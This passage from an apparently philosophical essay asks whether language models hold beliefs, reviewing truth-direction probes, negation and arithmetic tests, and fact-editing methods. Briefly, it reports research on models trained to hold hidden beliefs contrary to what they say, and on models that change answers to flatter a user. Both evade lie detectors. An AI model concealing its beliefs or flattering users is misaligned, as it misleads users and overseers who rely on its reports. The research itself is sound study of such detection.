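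*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) raised this objection and found that both methods failed on simple tests. Azaria and Mitchell's statements had included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that on one set of common facts, adding negated statements lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated statements. Negating a statement reverses both its truth and whether it matches common opinion, so the probes had detected neither.

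Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that large enough models do represent truth along a direction. Their probes transferred to new topics if the training statements included negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why this mattered. They approximated the activity for a statement as:

activity ≈ *m* + *t* × *G* + *t* × *n* × *P*

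Here *m* is the average activity for the topic. The number *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *n* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. *G* and *P* are directions. *G* always points from false to true. *P* does so only when the statement is affirmative, and with a negated statement it points the opposite way.

We can see the effect in two dimensions, with *m* at zero, *G* = (1, 0) and *P* = (0, 1):

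| Statement | Activity | Score if *w* = (1, 1) | Score if *w* = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −1) | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.27 |

A probe trained on only the first two statements will learn (1, 1), which separates them more widely but doesn't separate the negated statements. Training on all four gives (1, 0), which separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated.

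Bürger and colleagues found these two directions in models from several families. When they trained their classifier on five of six topics and tested it on the sixth, it was 94% accurate. It was also 94% accurate on role-played conversations in which a model either lied or told the truth, for example while playing an estate agent asked about termites. An ordinary linear probe was equally accurate on the left-out topics but only 79% accurate on the conversations.

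How well a probe works on negated statements depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, which means it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. We should expect this if *P* is longer than *G*. If *P* were (0, 2) in our example, the probe would favour *w* = (1, 2), and "Paris is not in Australia" would get a total of −3 although it is true. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, the two directions mattered about equally, and in later layers *G* mattered more. Results also depend on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though any AUROC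 above 0.5 counted as success.

So in more capable models, probes can find more than which names go together. But these tests can't separate truth from common opinion, because nearly everyone who has a view on where Paris is has the right one. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because researchers need uncontroversial statements to train and test a probe, and on those statements truth and common opinion coincide.

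### Sums, stories and flattery

Arithmetic can avoid this problem because we can easily write equations that nobody has written before. Poulis and colleagues used equations with one, two or three operations on numbers below 100. For single operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, probes in the later layers separated true equations from false ones well. A probe trained on these equations also separated true statements about cities from false ones, with an average AUROC of 0.96 in layer 25. A feature specific to city names would not easily explain this result.

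The probes did much worse on longer equations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. A probe trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on those with three. The training text probably contains many of the single sums but not most of the longer equations. So the probes failed where a true equation is less likely to be one that people have written. This doesn't show that the model tracks only what people have written, because it may not have been able to do the longer sums. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, and they tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

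Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used the larger Llama-3.3-70B and statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others, but the labels didn't always match literal truth. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counted as true, although there was no Frodo. That sentence could be read as short for a true claim about a novel, but the labels on the ethical statements can't be explained this way. Those statements describe actions, and Ying and colleagues labelled them by whether the action was right, even though someone could truthfully report a wrong action. The transfer therefore isn't strong evidence for a general representation of truth, because a direction that works for all five types may track something broader, such as whether a sentence would be acceptable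 in its setting.

The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the model had been instructed to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie because it went against what the user expected. The result on this second set fits neither a probe for literal truth, which should have an AUROC near 0, nor a probe for honesty in their sense, which should have one near 1.

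Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the sets together, and it did well on all of them. They concluded that a general truth direction exists and that training on one set had failed to find it. But a single probe can succeed on two subjects even if the model represents truth along an unrelated direction for each. Suppose true and false statements about cities produce the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false sums produce (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe with *w* = (1, 1) classifies all of them correctly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be a combination of separate directions like this one.

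*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed how a network trained only to predict text could learn to separate true statements from false ones. In the training text, true statements tended to occur together, as did false ones. A small network first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate truths from falsehoods, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict the next words. On this account, the distinction depends on which statements occur together in the text. If reliable-looking texts repeated a myth, the network would presumably group the myth with the truths.

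### How one sentence affects another

A holist would expect a model's treatment of one statement to depend on its treatment of others. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of sentences. In one pair, the premise is that four children are playing in water, and the hypothesis, which follows from it, is that the children are wet. The researchers measured where the hypothesis fell along a truth direction with and without the premise.

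One probe on Llama2-7b, trained on science questions without premises, gave hypotheses an average score of 0.50 when they appeared alone. The average rose to 0.78 after premises that supported the hypothesis and fell to 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. But random characters in place of the premises changed the score by about as much, on average, as the real premises did. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved the change caused by random characters.

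Schouten and colleagues also changed the model's activity directly, shifting the representation of a premise towards "false" along the truth direction without changing the text. Hypotheses that followed from the premise then became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that contradicted it became more probable. The model's later judgements therefore depended partly on where the premise's representation lay along the truth direction.

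Here, judgements of truth depend on one another, and an atomist can accept that. When someone stops believing that the children are in the water, she has less reason to believe that they are wet, but "wet" means what it did before. The effect of random characters is no better evidence for holism about content, because it is more natural to say that they disturbed the model's judgement than that they changed what the hypothesis meant.

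### When a state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | How far models meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer | Well for simple facts, poorly for longer sums |
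| Coherence | It respects "and", "or" and "not", and stays the same when we rephrase a sentence | Partly, and better in more capable models |
| Uniformity | We can read it in the same way whatever the subject | Disputed |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Partly, with small effects |

As Herrmann and Levinstein note, accuracy plays the role that charity played for Davidson's interpreter. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, so that a model trained on falsehoods could still qualify. They chose accuracy because reasonableness is harder to test and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones.

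Instructions complicate the question of coherence. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the truth direction in early and middle layers was nearly at right angles to the one they found without the question. A probe trained without the question could fail in some layers when they added it, even though the statement was the same.

Uniformity matters less for truth conditions than the other three criteria do. A model could represent truth one way in statements about cities and another way in sums, and each representation could still be right or wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because researchers who needed a different probe for every subject could not discover beliefs they did not already know about.

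The evidence on use is mixed. Marks and Tegmark shifted a model's activity along their truth directions, which made it more likely to call a false statement true. Ying and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one subject raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, but the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The general direction best meets the uniformity condition but did worse on use, which is a reason to doubt that the model itself uses it to represent truth.

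None of the four conditions directly requires that a model can have false beliefs, though a state has a truth condition only if it could be false. Most experiments can't identify false beliefs well, because they score a probe by how often it agrees with the facts. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the probe correctly detects that belief, the researchers count the probe as wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also criticize existing methods and use more than two categories. A probe with only "true" and "false" has to assign the model a belief about every statement, including the statement that the number of stars is even.

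Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. He checked for these beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning and testing whether the beliefs carried over to new tasks. Probes that had worked on models told to lie did much worse on these models. A method that judged the written reasoning reached an accuracy of 0.82, but this was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

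### Editing a single fact

Researchers can also try to change a model's beliefs. The simplest method is to state the new fact in the prompt. Other methods change the model's weights so that it gives the new answer even when the prompt doesn't include the fact.

A layer with three weights shows how such an edit works. The layer multiplies its weights by the three numbers that represent a landmark and adds up the results. If the total is above 0, the model says that the landmark is in Paris, and if it is below 0, in Rome. The weights are (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the pattern for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 1, 0), so the total is 1. To move the tower to Rome, we want a total of −1, which is a change of −2. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is the desired change multiplied by the pattern and divided by the pattern's squared length:

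−2 × (1, 1, 0)/2 = (−1, −1, 0)

The new weights are (−0.5, −0.5, 1). They also affect other landmarks:

| Landmark | Pattern | Total before | Total after | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 | yes |
| "Iron Lady", a nickname for the tower | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Louvre | (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Arc de Triomphe | (1, 1, 0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 | no |

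The edit did not change the location of "the Iron Lady", which is another name for the Eiffel Tower, but it accidentally changed the location of the Arc de Triomphe to Rome. The effect on each name depends on how much its pattern overlaps with the pattern for "the Eiffel Tower", regardless of how the two are logically related. Real editing methods change far more weights and often try to protect other facts, but they face both problems.

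Cohen and colleagues designed a test called RippleEdits to measure what follows from an edit. Its six criteria are easiest to explain with an invented family. Suppose we edit a model so that Ada has a second brother, Dan:

| Criterion | What the edited model should say |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Dan has a sister, Ada |
| Compositionality I | Ada has a brother who is a dentist (if Dan is one) |
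| Compositionality II | The head of the school has a brother called Dan (if Ada is the head) |
| Subject aliasing | Addie has a brother called Dan (if people also call Ada "Addie") |
| Preservation | Ada's first brother is still her brother |
| Relation specificity | Ada's birthplace is the same as before |

According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change the weights got fewer than half of these related facts right. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edits also spread to related facts more reliably when they concerned little-known people and things, perhaps because the model had less old information to override.

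More recent results are hard to compare with these. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies RippleEdits to models that fill in missing words instead of always writing from left to right. On logical generalization, one model scored 0.33 on only nine edits, and another scored 0.50 on only eight. The paper warns against comparing scores across conditions, because they cover only the edits that succeeded.

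*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) examines the unwanted effects of editing a fact in a collection of 11,427 facts and finds them even in facts about entirely different subjects. Its measure of how entangled two facts are in the model's representations predicted these effects much better than an earlier method did. In our small layer, we could measure entanglement by the overlap between patterns, which would pick out the Arc de Triomphe.

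These accidents, like the network's prediction that gorillas like onions, are evidence of distributed storage. An atomist can accept them too, because the edit may have given the model a false belief about the Arc without changing what any name refers to.

### Did the edit change a belief?

Suppose an edited model generates the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" but still generates text that places the Iron Lady in Paris and the Louvre within walking distance of the tower. One interpretation is that the edit changed the model's output but not its beliefs. Davidson thought that beliefs must form a largely coherent pattern, so he would have had reason to accept this interpretation if the model made no inferences from the sentence. In that respect the model would resemble the parrot that says "That is a cow".

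Another interpretation is that the model now has a false belief that conflicts with its other beliefs, as people sometimes do for years. This is more plausible the more the model uses the new sentence in other contexts, for instance if it suggests seeing the tower on a trip to Rome. The better results from prompts suggest that models can often work out what follows from a new fact, but don't always do so when the fact is introduced by changing their weights. But a model that reasons well from a prompt may only be reasoning from a supposition, as it would with a fairy tale.

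The edit might also have changed what the model means by "Eiffel Tower", so that its new sentence is true of something in Rome. Wilson's rule counts against this. If the model still says that the Eiffel Tower is made of iron, opened in 1889 and stands beside the Seine, these sentences are true of the tower in Paris. They outweigh the one false sentence about its location, as other sentences outweighed the one about Dobbin. The edited sentence is false because the others help to fix what the name refers to.

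An edit could therefore fail to spread even if holism about what fixes reference is true. If the edit did spread, that wouldn't establish holism either. Anyone who learns that Ada has a brother called Dan can conclude that Dan has a sister, whether or not the meanings of "brother" and "sister" depend on that person's other beliefs. To test whether contents depend on one another, researchers would have to check whether an edit changes the truth conditions of other sentences, not only which of them the model accepts. For example, they could edit a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then test whether it still applies the name to photographs of the tower in Paris.
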